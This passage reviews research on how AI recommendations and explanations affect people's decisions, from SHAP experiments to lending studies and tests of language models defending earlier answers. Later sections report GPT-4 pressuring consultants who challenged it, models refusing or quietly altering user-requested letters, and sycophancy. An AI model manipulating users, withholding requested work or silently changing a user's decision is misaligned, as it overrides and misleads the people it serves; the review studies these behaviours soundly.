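In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the AI's recommendation is right but its explanation is wrong. This experiment is separate from the radiology trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. The 160 participants identified buildings in photographs as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six photographs alone, then 12 in one of four conditions, then another six alone. The AI's answer was always correct. The researchers had GPT-4o write the wrong explanations, which pointed to things visible in the photograph but described features of a different style.

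At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed fairly well with two human raters' scores. The table shows accuracy at each stage and the description scores. The "before" figures are calculated from the reported gains.

| Shown in the middle stage | Before | During | After | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
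| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. Once the AI was gone, people who had seen wrong explanations classified 63.3% of buildings correctly, which was better than they had done at the start. They scored 9.2 percentage points lower than people who had seen correct explanations, or about half a photograph on a six-photograph test. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085), and they had already been 6.7 points behind before seeing any AI.

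Spitzer and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy fell sharply when the AI was removed. But accuracy had been high because the AI was giving everyone the correct answers, and it fell by almost the same amount for people who had seen wrong explanations (22.7 points) as for those who had seen none (22.5 points).

There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected people's reasoning. People who had seen them gave descriptions that scored lower than those from people who had seen only the AI's answers (corrected p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than those from people who had seen correct explanations or had no AI. So the wrong explanations may have left people able to recognise a style but slightly less able to say what defines it.

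That could matter when someone has to judge whether new evidence affects an old decision. The participants never had to do this, because they classified new buildings and received no further facts about the old ones.

### Knowing how much one knows

Confidence could also affect later decisions, because people who are sure of themselves have less reason to check. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments on whether explanations improve people's judgement of how likely they are to be right, which is part of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Before starting the task, everyone saw three examples of an AI's predictions, and some participants also saw SHAP charts of how the AI generally used each input. For each case in the task, participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or hand it over to the AI permanently, without knowing what the AI would predict.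 They made no decisions before seeing the charts, so the researchers compared the two groups.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents priced four apartments each, and a price counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real one. Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected 54.2% of their prices to be correct, but 10.8% were. Those who had seen the charts expected 43.7% to be correct, and 14.4% were. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, so the charts seem to have made agents more realistic about their accuracy without making them better at pricing.

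The agents who saw the charts also handed over more cases to the AI (54% versus 41%), and the average error across all cases fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. They would have done even better by handing over every case, since the AI's average error was about €114,000.

The researchers checked whether agents had learned to price apartments from the charts. For one of the four apartments, agents had to choose whether to hand it over before seeing any details, so they couldn't hand it over because it looked difficult. If the charts had taught agents to price better, their errors should have been smaller on the apartments they kept this way too, but the researchers found no improvement. With only one such apartment per agent, they could have missed a modest improvement. Agents who saw the charts also gave apartment features about the same weight as agents who didn't.

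The second experiment had similar results with 152 people who worked in finance or insurance and predicted whether borrowers had repaid past loans. On average, they overestimated their accuracy by 11.8 points without the charts and by 4.2 points with them. They also became slightly better at telling hard loans from easy ones. People in an earlier test had been right about 46.2% of the hard loans and 80.5% of the easy ones, a gap of 34 points. Participants' confidence differed between easy and hard loans by 2.3 points without the charts and 5.2 points with them. However, people who were already underconfident about easy loans became more so with the charts.

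Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach differed from their own. The researchers didn't randomly assign this disagreement, so these people might have been less confident for other reasons. The result seems at odds with the apartment experiment by Bauer and colleagues, in which explanations had less influence when they conflicted with people's beliefs. The researchers suggest that a general overview of the AI's logic may make people notice what they have overlooked, whereas explanations for each case make it easier to pick out what they agree with. People can also doubt their own method and still keep using it, so both results could be right.

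Lower confidence won't necessarily make people more willing to revisit a decision. The estate agents became less sure of themselves, but their opinion of the AI's accuracy didn't change significantly. Someone in that position might be quicker to reopen their own decision but slower to overrule one the AI recommended. The experiments couldn't test either possibility, because participants couldn't take back a case they had handed over and saw no results until the end.

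### Comparing the three

| | Changed reasoning? | Changed confidence? | Decision left unrevised after contrary evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | Yes, people gave features different weights after the AI was gone | Used to sort beliefs, not as a main result | Not tested |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Possibly, worse descriptions than with the answer alone | Not tested | Not tested |
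| *Knowing (Not) to Know* | No change found | Yes, lower and more realistic | Not tested |

The result closest to an unrevised decision is participants' return to agreeableness in the investment game. But they were holding on to their own belief, and the AI's explanation was evidence against it. If a justification kept people attached to an AI's recommendation, the explanation would instead support the view they held on to.

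*Knowing (Not) to Know* also comes closest of these studies to replicating the apartment experiment, since it used SHAP explanations with people from the same profession. Its agents did not change how they weighed apartment features, possibly because they saw general charts once instead of explanations for eight separate apartments. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about how often explanations change people's reasoning.

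### Newer studies without the AI

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also took an AI away, but they tested the effect of having AI help at all and didn't compare recommendations with and without explanations. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the gains from using an AI assistant carried over to a later exercise without it, and the researchers found no sign that earlier use did harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In one of its experiments, 667 people solved fraction problems, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the middle 11 problems. Because people might do worse just because something on their screen has vanished, the others had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which also disappeared before the final test.

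Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) examined what happens to people's decision skills when an organisation withdraws a predictive tool, in *The effects of discontinuing machine learning decision support*. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Dependency Dilemma* that such tools can undermine skill development. A person who never learned to judge cases alone may struggle to recognise when an old decision has become wrong, even if they are willing to reopen it.

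Most of these experiments measured people soon after the AI disappeared. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were true before, during and after conversations with a chatbot. They were more accurate with the chatbot's help, but their accuracy on new items right after the conversations declined from week to week. Their accuracy at the start of each session showed no comparable decline, so some of the effect had worn off between sessions. The investment game took about 27 minutes, and what its participants learned from the AI's explanations might have worn off just as quickly.

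## What happens in lending, investment and project screening?

Lending and investment should be good areas for studying whether people revisit decisions, because it usually becomes clear over time whether a decision was right. A borrower repays or defaults, and the lender can compare that result with the reasons an AI tool gave at the start. But researchers who work with lenders and banks have mostly used these results to score decisions, without showing them to the people who made the decisions. All the studies below include a recommendation and most include an explanation, but none shows what people did when later evidence went against a decision they had already made.

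### Loan officers who could see the reasons

Some of the best evidence in favour of explanations comes from lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The four groups of evaluators differed in whether they had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain differed between groups.

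In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview, Lu was asked how the team had encouraged officers to disagree with the AI, and replied that they had varied whether officers could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals. The experiment therefore tested explanations, although the article's statement that officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations could suggest that they were told to be sceptical. The experiment doesn't show whether simply telling officers to question an algorithm would help.

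According to Lu, officers who saw the algorithm's rationale didn't disagree with it much more often, but they picked better moments to do so. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Officers who saw the rationale were more likely to override the algorithm, and to be right, when its reasons seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. For instance, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors. An officer who saw only the recommendation would miss the contradiction.

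Most of the medical trials did not produce this result, in which people reject wrong recommendations more often without rejecting many more right ones. The result fits the verification account, because an officer can spot a contradiction without more facts. However, contradictions are probably most common in borderline cases, where an algorithm is more likely to be wrong anyway. Contradictions could still be a useful warning, but successful overrides in those cases don't prove that officers understood what had gone wrong.

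Explanations may help people only when they have other information to compare them with. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied the amount of information, the presence of machine explanations, and whether a human took part. Human evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only the explanations. When they had both, they brought the default rate significantly below the machine's own. Lu and Zhang write that the combination fosters "rethinking" and reduces gender bias, but this rethinking happened within a single approval decision, before anyone knew how the loan would turn out.

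The two experiments shouldn't count as fully independent. They share two researchers and may share a lender, since *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) describes Lu and Zhang's partner as a microlending platform in China.

### Narratives and rejected ideas

Written reasons helped less in a competition for new ideas. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions. They worked without AI, with unexplained recommendations to pass or fail a proposal, or with recommendations and a narrative explanation. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject.

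That 19% covers both AI groups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the narratives. An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, compares these groups directly. Screeners judged proposals from a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs, with recommendations from GPT-4. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendations 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4 gave a narrative than when it gave only a verdict. The narrative made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

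The narratives therefore influenced screeners most on the criteria that were hardest to check. A screener can check whether a proposal has a working prototype with or without a narrative, but if the model fails a proposal for not being innovative enough, the screener has only their own opinion to weigh against a well-written argument.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to overrule GPT-4, particularly when they had a narrative. The narratives may have encouraged scrutiny, but the researchers acknowledge that screeners who already disagreed might have clicked around for facts to support their view.

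In the 2025 version, both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone. Screeners given narratives complied with the AI's recommendations more than those given unexplained recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

The two versions differ on wrongly rejected ideas. When summarising the draft's results, Lane and colleagues reported that AI help made screeners 9 points more likely to reject a proposal, but didn't say whether the extra rejections were mistakes. In the 2025 version, they add that narratives may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Their cautious wording is justified because it is hard to establish how good a new idea is, even after somebody has carried it out.

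### Refusals leave no evidence behind

A wrong rejection is also less likely to come to light than a wrong approval. In the competition, a proposal that passed went on to another round, where other judges might catch the mistake, while a rejected one was eliminated. Similarly, a lender can see when a borrower defaults, but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

This can make a harmful explanation look helpful. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 800 of them would repay. Officers who see only recommendations refuse 200 people, half of them wrongly. That leaves 800 loans, of which 100 default, a rate of 12.5%. If the tool then adds persuasive narratives, and officers refuse another 50 people, 40 of whom would have repaid, the lender has 750 loans and 90 defaults. Its recorded default rate improves to 12.0%, even though most of the extra refusals were mistakes.

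The physicians who gave the drug to fewer "low" patients faced a similar problem. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, too, explanations steered people away from borrowers who mostly repaid. A lower default rate is therefore weak evidence that officers have become better at judging applicants.

Lu goes further in the ASU News interview, saying that well-targeted disagreement reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. To confirm this, a lender would need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the most direct way to find out is to lend to some of them. A lender that wants its officers to revisit refusals faces the same difficulty, because they will usually see evidence against a refusal only if the applicant provides it.

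### Two effects that nearly cancel out

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how explanations might lead people both towards and away from mistakes. Online, 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

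The researchers counted harmful switches, where a participant dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, where a participant dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one. The average participant made 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. The reported correlations imply that people who saw explanations made, on average, about 0.29 more harmful switches and 0.08 more helpful ones than people who didn't. With 200 participants, either difference could easily be due to chance.

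Matschak and colleagues emphasise a different result, which concerns how transparent people felt the AI was. Explanations made it seem more transparent. In their statistical model, this feeling went with fewer harmful switches directly, but also with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the outcome, both of which went with more harmful switches. Multiplying along each path gives the net effect of explanations in standard deviations:

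0.192 × (−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217) ≈ 0.03

The 0.192 is the effect of explanations on perceived transparency. The numbers in brackets are the direct effect of transparency, then its effects through trust and through responsibility. The total is roughly one extra harmful switch for every 11 people, each of whom judged 12 cars. The two sides almost cancel out, so the experiment gives little reason to think explanations did much overall harm or good.

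The direction of the paths is also uncertain, because participants rated the AI's competence and responsibility in a survey after finishing the task. Someone who had followed the AI several times might have rated it as competent as a way of making sense of their own behaviour, in which case the switching would have come before the trust.

Still, the result about responsibility is relevant to whether people revisit decisions, because those who can blame the AI may have less need to defend one when bad news arrives. An experiment without feedback can't test this.

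### When the reasons sound familiar

Explanations can also change how confident people are in a decision without changing the decision. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested this in a European public employment agency, which isn't a financial setting but where the task resembles credit scoring. Counsellors rated newly unemployed people's risk of being out of work for at least a year as low, medium or high. They first saw an algorithm's rating, then kept or replaced it, and finally rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Counsellors in three job centres also saw the six inputs that had contributed most to the algorithm's rating, according to SHAP, while those in three others did not.

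The researchers used the counsellors' ratings to identify the seven facts that counsellors seemed to rely on most, such as age and earlier long-term unemployment, then counted how many were among SHAP's top six. If people feel surer about clear-cut cases, confidence should rise with this overlap whether or not the counsellor sees SHAP. They therefore subtracted the rise in the centres without SHAP from the rise in the centres with it.

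In a comparison of cases with at least four overlapping facts and cases with none, seeing SHAP explanations added 0.28 points of confidence on a five-point scale. The effect shrank to 0.08 when the comparison group included cases with one overlapping fact, and to 0.03 when it included cases with two. Only the 0.28-point effect is large enough to matter much.

Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It resembles double counting, because a counsellor who already believes that age matters learns little from seeing age on a list, yet becomes more confident. But showing counsellors SHAP's list seems to have lowered their confidence when it had little in common with their beliefs. Similarly, the estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* became less sure of themselves when the AI's approach differed from their own. If unfamiliar reasons do lower confidence, they might make a decision easier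 to reopen.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Six job centres are very few to randomise, so differences between them could account for part of the effect. The counsellors also gave their ratings after seeing the algorithm's, so the seven facts may partly reflect what they had learned from the algorithm. Bauer and colleagues' study of property professionals shows that people can pick up such beliefs from SHAP values.

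Unusually, the counsellors could easily revisit a case by rerunning the model at any time, for example while talking to the person. The agency could also have found out within about a year who was still unemployed. But Wan and colleagues analysed only confidence. It would be useful to know whether counsellors who had seen familiar reasons were less likely to change a rating after a rerun.

### Choosing not to see the reasons

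*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) let participants choose whether to see an explanation, whereas researchers made that choice in all of the experiments above. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The study's public registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (AEA RCT Registry), describes one group whose pay depended on repayment and another whose pay didn't. Some participants learned that the borrowers differed in race and gender, while others learned only of a trivial difference, such as whether a phone number was odd or even.

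When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most money. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who don't know why the AI prefers one borrower can take the profitable option without feeling that they are discriminating.

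The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. People who were too busy or bored should have skipped those explanations too, so this is good evidence that the participants were avoiding an uncomfortable discovery.

In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations for a less emotional reason. They didn't think through how they would use one together with what they already knew. Suppose an officer has learned from a phone call that the late payments on an applicant's file are a mistake. The AI rates the applicant as a high risk, and the officer thinks it equally likely that the AI is reacting to the late payments or to a low income. Lending would earn $500 in the first case and lose $900 in the second:

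lending without an explanation = 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 900 = −$200, so refuse and earn nothing

lending only if the reason is late payments = 0.5 × 500 = $250

In this invented example, the explanation is worth $250 even though it contains no new facts about the applicant. An officer who asks only whether a list of inputs can predict repayment would consider it worthless.

Later evidence puts people in much the same position as the phone call does. An officer who skipped the AI's reasons in March won't know in June that a corrected payment record undermines the recommendation. An officer who has already earned a bonus on the loan may want to know even less. This remains a guess, because participants in Chan's experiments weren't asked to revisit their decisions. It's also uncertain whether people avoid other kinds of bad news, since participants in Schultze and colleagues' escalation experiments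 did not.

### A banker in the loop

People can become attached to a recommendation because of who gives it, regardless of the reasons given for it. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. They built an AI that recommended which loans to invest in, then had bankers review its advice and make the final recommendation. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers would get but not its average quality.

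Next, the researchers approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision and judged the risks, received advice, and then made a final decision. The advice came from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker who used the AI without the researchers mentioning it. Customers moved their decisions closer to the advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans, and ended up better off as a result. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference.

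Customers did not follow advice from a banker and an AI together more than advice from just a banker, as they should have if they had believed the pair would spot more than either could alone. A follow-up online experiment also suggested that the banker's involvement worked through emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was better. The bankers had altered some of the AI's advice, so the content of the advice may still account for part of what happened in the branches.

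The study varied the source of the advice but not the reasons given for it. Nothing happened to the loans between the customers' first and second decisions, so customers could change their decision only in response to the advice. Emotional trust could matter more once a loan goes bad. A customer might find it awkward to sell an investment that a banker recommended in person, or might be quicker to ask that banker whether the advice still holds.

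### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made the lender's decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back to make the final decision on the AI's recommendations, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which left the AI less room to charge risky borrowers more. The study estimates how much profit the officers added to the AI's recommendations on loans approved in 2024. It doesn't compare the three periods.

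The AI analyzes more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer may learn information that was unavailable to the AI, such as the story behind a lawsuit or an offer of help from the family. As in the medical examples, new evidence comes after the recommendation, but here the officer has not yet made a decision to defend.

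On average, the officers added to profits. They added more when their notes contained this kind of personal information, but the effect was modest, at 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation, or about 600 to 1,400 yuan on a loan of 300,000 yuan. Officers added less when they came from the borrower's hometown, had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were working at peak hours.

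Officers also added less to profits when they asked for figures the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues treat such requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unreasonable distrust of algorithms. But an officer might ask for a bank statement again because something in it looks wrong. Officers probably do this more often in doubtful cases, so lower profits on those loans don't show that the checking was a mistake.

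The average gain is uncertain too, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. The calculation assumes borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms, according to discussion slides published by ABFER, an Asian network of finance researchers. Suppose the AI recommends 200,000 yuan, the officer lends 300,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the larger repayments. The calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as a default as well, so it understates the harm done by the officer's change. It also understates the benefit when an officer cuts a loan to an affordable size.

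Loan officers eventually got one form of feedback on outcomes in July 2024, when the company began explicitly counting the quality of their past loans, including defaults over the previous 12 months, in their evaluations. After that, personal information added more to profits, and hometown ties and similar problems did less damage, but signs of algorithm aversion and fatigue were linked to more damage. The policy may not be the cause, because other things may have changed at the company in the same months.

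Even here, officers rarely had reason to revisit a particular loan, because a different department handled repayments and any debt collection after approval. Each approval was a line of credit that borrowers drew on four times on average, so each withdrawal could still have prompted another look. Officers also had to write down their reasons for each decision, which may make a decision harder to abandon, as Davies's experiments suggest. Handing the loan to another department may therefore be a useful safeguard, if that department has the authority to question the original decision.

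### What happened after each decision

| Study | Did explanations vary? | Could people return to the decision? | Did outcomes arrive later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, shown or hidden | Not studied | Yes, used to score decisions |
| Lu and Zhang | Yes | Not studied | Yes, used to score decisions |
| Lane and colleagues | Yes, narrative or none | Not studied | No |
| Matschak and colleagues | Yes, SHAP or none | Only straight after the AI's answer | No |
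| Wan and colleagues | Yes, by job centre | Yes, by rerunning the model, but the analysis left this out | Not used |
| Chan | Yes, and people could decline them | Not studied | Only through some participants' bonuses |
| Yang and colleagues | No, the adviser varied | Only straight after the advice | Not before the final decision |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Not studied, and another department took over | Yes, and they later counted in officers' evaluations |

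None of these studies tracked investors whose investments lost money, so they can't show whether people keep a bad investment for longer when a tool repeats its reasons for buying. The savings bank could test this with its customers. Suppose a customer has put €1,000 into a loan and the borrower misses a payment. If half of such loans are repaid in full and the other half return nothing, the investment is now worth €500 on average, ignoring interest, and a customer who can sell it for €600 should normally do so. The bank could tell all customers in this position about the missed payment and repeat the AI's original reasons to a randomly chosen half. Those customers would already have read the reasons when they invested, so if they sold less often than the others, the repetition itself would be keeping them in a losing investment.

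## What happens when people ask an AI to defend its earlier answer?

In that proposed test, the savings bank would send customers the AI's original reasons again. A language model, by contrast, will write a new justification when someone questions its recommendation. If a doctor tells a chatbot that a scan doesn't fit its diagnosis, the chatbot may argue against the objection, which a SHAP chart can't do.

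Conversation can also make an argument more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some people read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o and others discussed the issue with GPT-4o. The conversation shifted opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than the message, which implies shifts of about ten points and seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The study measured political opinions, and participants had no recommendation to act on and saw no contrary evidence afterwards.

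### Consultants who checked GPT-4's work

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, examines how a model responds when professionals try to check its answer. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers had picked a case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. They logged the conversations and identified where consultants tried to check GPT-4's answer by checking facts, exposing inconsistencies or flaws, or simply disagreeing. They then labelled the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

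Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how GPT-4's replies changed as consultants kept challenging them. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. In one reply, it blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, warns that so much unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their expert judgement.

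Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, while Walsh mentions 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* adds that there were 132 attempts at checking. Walsh's article reads as if the 72 wrote all the prompts, but that would be about 60 each for a single business case. More probably, all 244 consultants wrote the prompts, about 18 each, and 72 of them made the 132 attempts, though none of these accounts explains how the figures relate. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4, which may be a bigger problem than how it answered those who did.

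### What the consultants' study can't show

The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that checking caused the persuasion. GPT-4 might have written longer and more insistent replies late in any conversation, even when the consultant wasn't checking its answer. The consultants who objected several times were also those who weren't satisfied by the earlier replies.

The categories are also very broad. Suppose a consultant points out a wrong growth figure and the model replies, "Sorry, you're right, growth was 4%, so I now recommend the other brand." With its apology, agreement and figure, that reply could count as an appeal to credibility, emotion and logic all at once, even though it is the correction the consultant needed. So the tactics alone don't show whether the model is defending its answer or correcting it. The more important result is that GPT-4 kept its original conclusion.

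Skills4Good AI claims that pushback led to escalation "without exception" in all 132 attempts. The company sells a course on checking AI output, and neither Walsh nor Stackpole repeats the claim.

These accounts also describe GPT-4's replies but not how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Randazzo told Walsh that the human ends up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. That may well happen, but a consultant could also read a long defence and still choose a different brand.

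Downes (2026), an education researcher who reviewed the paper on his website, doubts that the case has a correct answer and says a business student might defend their own approach the same way. He also notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023. His doubt about a correct answer matters for the choice of brand, because defending a reasonable choice is not a fault. It matters less if GPT-4 defended figures that were plainly wrong.

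The study includes a recommendation and many justifications. The contrary evidence is weaker, because consultants drew their objections from a case file they already had and received no new facts after making a decision.

### Do newer models still argue?

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested six models released in 2026. (This Yang did not work on the savings-bank study.) In the first test, a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex four months earlier discussed the decision with each model for ten rounds. In some conversations the executive stood by the removal or wavered about it, then reversed course without giving a reason and asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the others the executive came to see the removal as a mistake, then reversed course, also without giving a reason, and asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

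In a second test, a founder talked through worries about taking a company public, concluded that it should stay private, and asked for an email to tell the board.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex | Wrote the board email as asked | Wrote it with a different decision | Withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 0 of 15 | 1 | 14 |
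| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 7 of 15 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 of 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 of 15 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 of 45 | 0 of 15 | 13 | 2 |

The models differed so much that it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general defend earlier positions. Claude mostly withheld the message about Alex and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Kimi wrote it more often than not, but usually refused outright when it didn't. GPT-5.5 wrote every message, but GPT-5.4 never wrote the board email as asked. It usually wrote that the company was pausing its plans to go public, although the founder had decided to drop them.

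The earlier conversation seems to have caused the resistance. When Yang sent five of the models the requests about Alex without that conversation, they wrote all 130 messages. Kimi and GLM also had something like a preference of their own for keeping Alex out, since they resisted bringing Alex back far more often than keeping Alex out.

The first column also overstates how closely some models followed instructions, because it counts any usable message, even one with changes nobody had requested. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained such changes. DeepSeek made them in 29 of its 44 messages, nearly always by adding apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language, so an executive who skimmed the draft could have apologised to Alex without meaning to.

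Yang interprets this behavior as models giving too much authority to what they have inferred about a user. But a good human assistant might also ask why someone had reversed a major decision without explanation. Yang acknowledges that the models might respond differently if users explained what had changed. In medicine and finance, users could usually do so by pointing to the scan or the missed payment. It is much harder to defend a model changing the decision in a letter it writes for the user, because the user may not notice.

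Yang's models were mostly defending a position they had developed with the user, whereas GPT-4 was defending its own analysis. The newer tests therefore don't replicate the consultants' study or show whether a 2026 model would still defend a wrong figure.

### Models that give in

Other research finds nearly the opposite problem: sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an extreme case, a model would drop a right answer at any objection. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite research by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which leading assistants sometimes favoured answers that matched a user's views over more truthful ones. The people who rated the answers sometimes preferred the less truthful ones, so training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy. They also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models approved of users'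 behaviour in personal conflicts substantially more often than other people did.

A model can agree with a user while still defending its earlier answer. In Walsh's account, GPT-4 told consultants "You are correct in your assessment" and went on defending its conclusion. Researchers would call that reply sycophantic if they counted agreeable phrases, but stubborn if they checked whether the recommendation had changed.

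Giving in is also harmful when people revisit decisions. Suppose a loan officer correctly refuses an applicant, who then writes a moving but irrelevant letter. If the officer asks the AI whether the letter changes anything and the AI agrees that it does, the officer may reverse a sound decision and believe they have checked it.

### Going back on a cancelled investment

Yang also tested how such replies affect people, in an experiment with 360 American adults. Participants imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. They chose and ranked their three strongest reasons for supporting it. Then they worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors, and sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants then chose to pull out completely, signed a statement saying why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation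 letter.

Yang had scripted the assistant's replies in advance and randomly chose which one each participant saw:

- **Compliance:** it wrote the cancellation letter.
- **Neutral challenge:** it questioned the decision without mentioning anything specific from earlier.
- **Permission:** it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first.
- **Hard resistance:** it openly opposed going ahead and cited their earlier work together.
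- **Soft resistance:** it questioned the decision by bringing up the participant's own top-ranked reason for investing.
- **Substitution:** it wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't point this out.

At the end, participants said whether they wanted to cancel the investment or only suspend it until more funding arrived. The second column below shows how many reversed their decision to cancel.

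| Assistant's reply | Went back on cancelling | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 43.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Neutral challenge | 56.7% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Permission | 57.4% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Hard resistance | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Soft resistance | 64.5% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Substitution | 70.0% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

This experiment comes unusually close to the full sequence. People made a decision, wrote reasons for it, received bad news, and then were given an argument for the original decision. But no AI had recommended that decision. The assistant had only helped write the letter, and under soft resistance it repeated the participant's reason rather than offering its own.

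The 43.3% under compliance matters most for interpreting the other figures. Nearly half of those participants went back on cancelling even though the assistant had done exactly what they asked. Since every participant had chosen to withdraw completely, the scenario may have led them to a decision that many didn't firmly hold. Soft resistance added about 21 percentage points to that baseline. This difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.020), but Yang compared five replies with compliance, and a standard correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

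It is also unclear whether repeating participants' reasons made any difference. The neutral challenge questioned the decision without quoting those reasons, and 56.7% of people went back on cancelling. The difference between this rate and the rate for soft resistance could easily be due to chance, so being asked to reconsider may have been enough. We would expect hearing one's own reasons again to have a stronger effect, because people in Davies's experiments held on longest to explanations they had written themselves.

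### People who chose to hear the assistant's view

The assistant asked 61 participants for permission to give its view, and 37 accepted while 24 declined. Of those who heard it, 67.6% reversed their decision to cancel, compared with 41.7% of those who didn't. People who already had doubts would have been more likely to want another opinion, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure the effect of listening.

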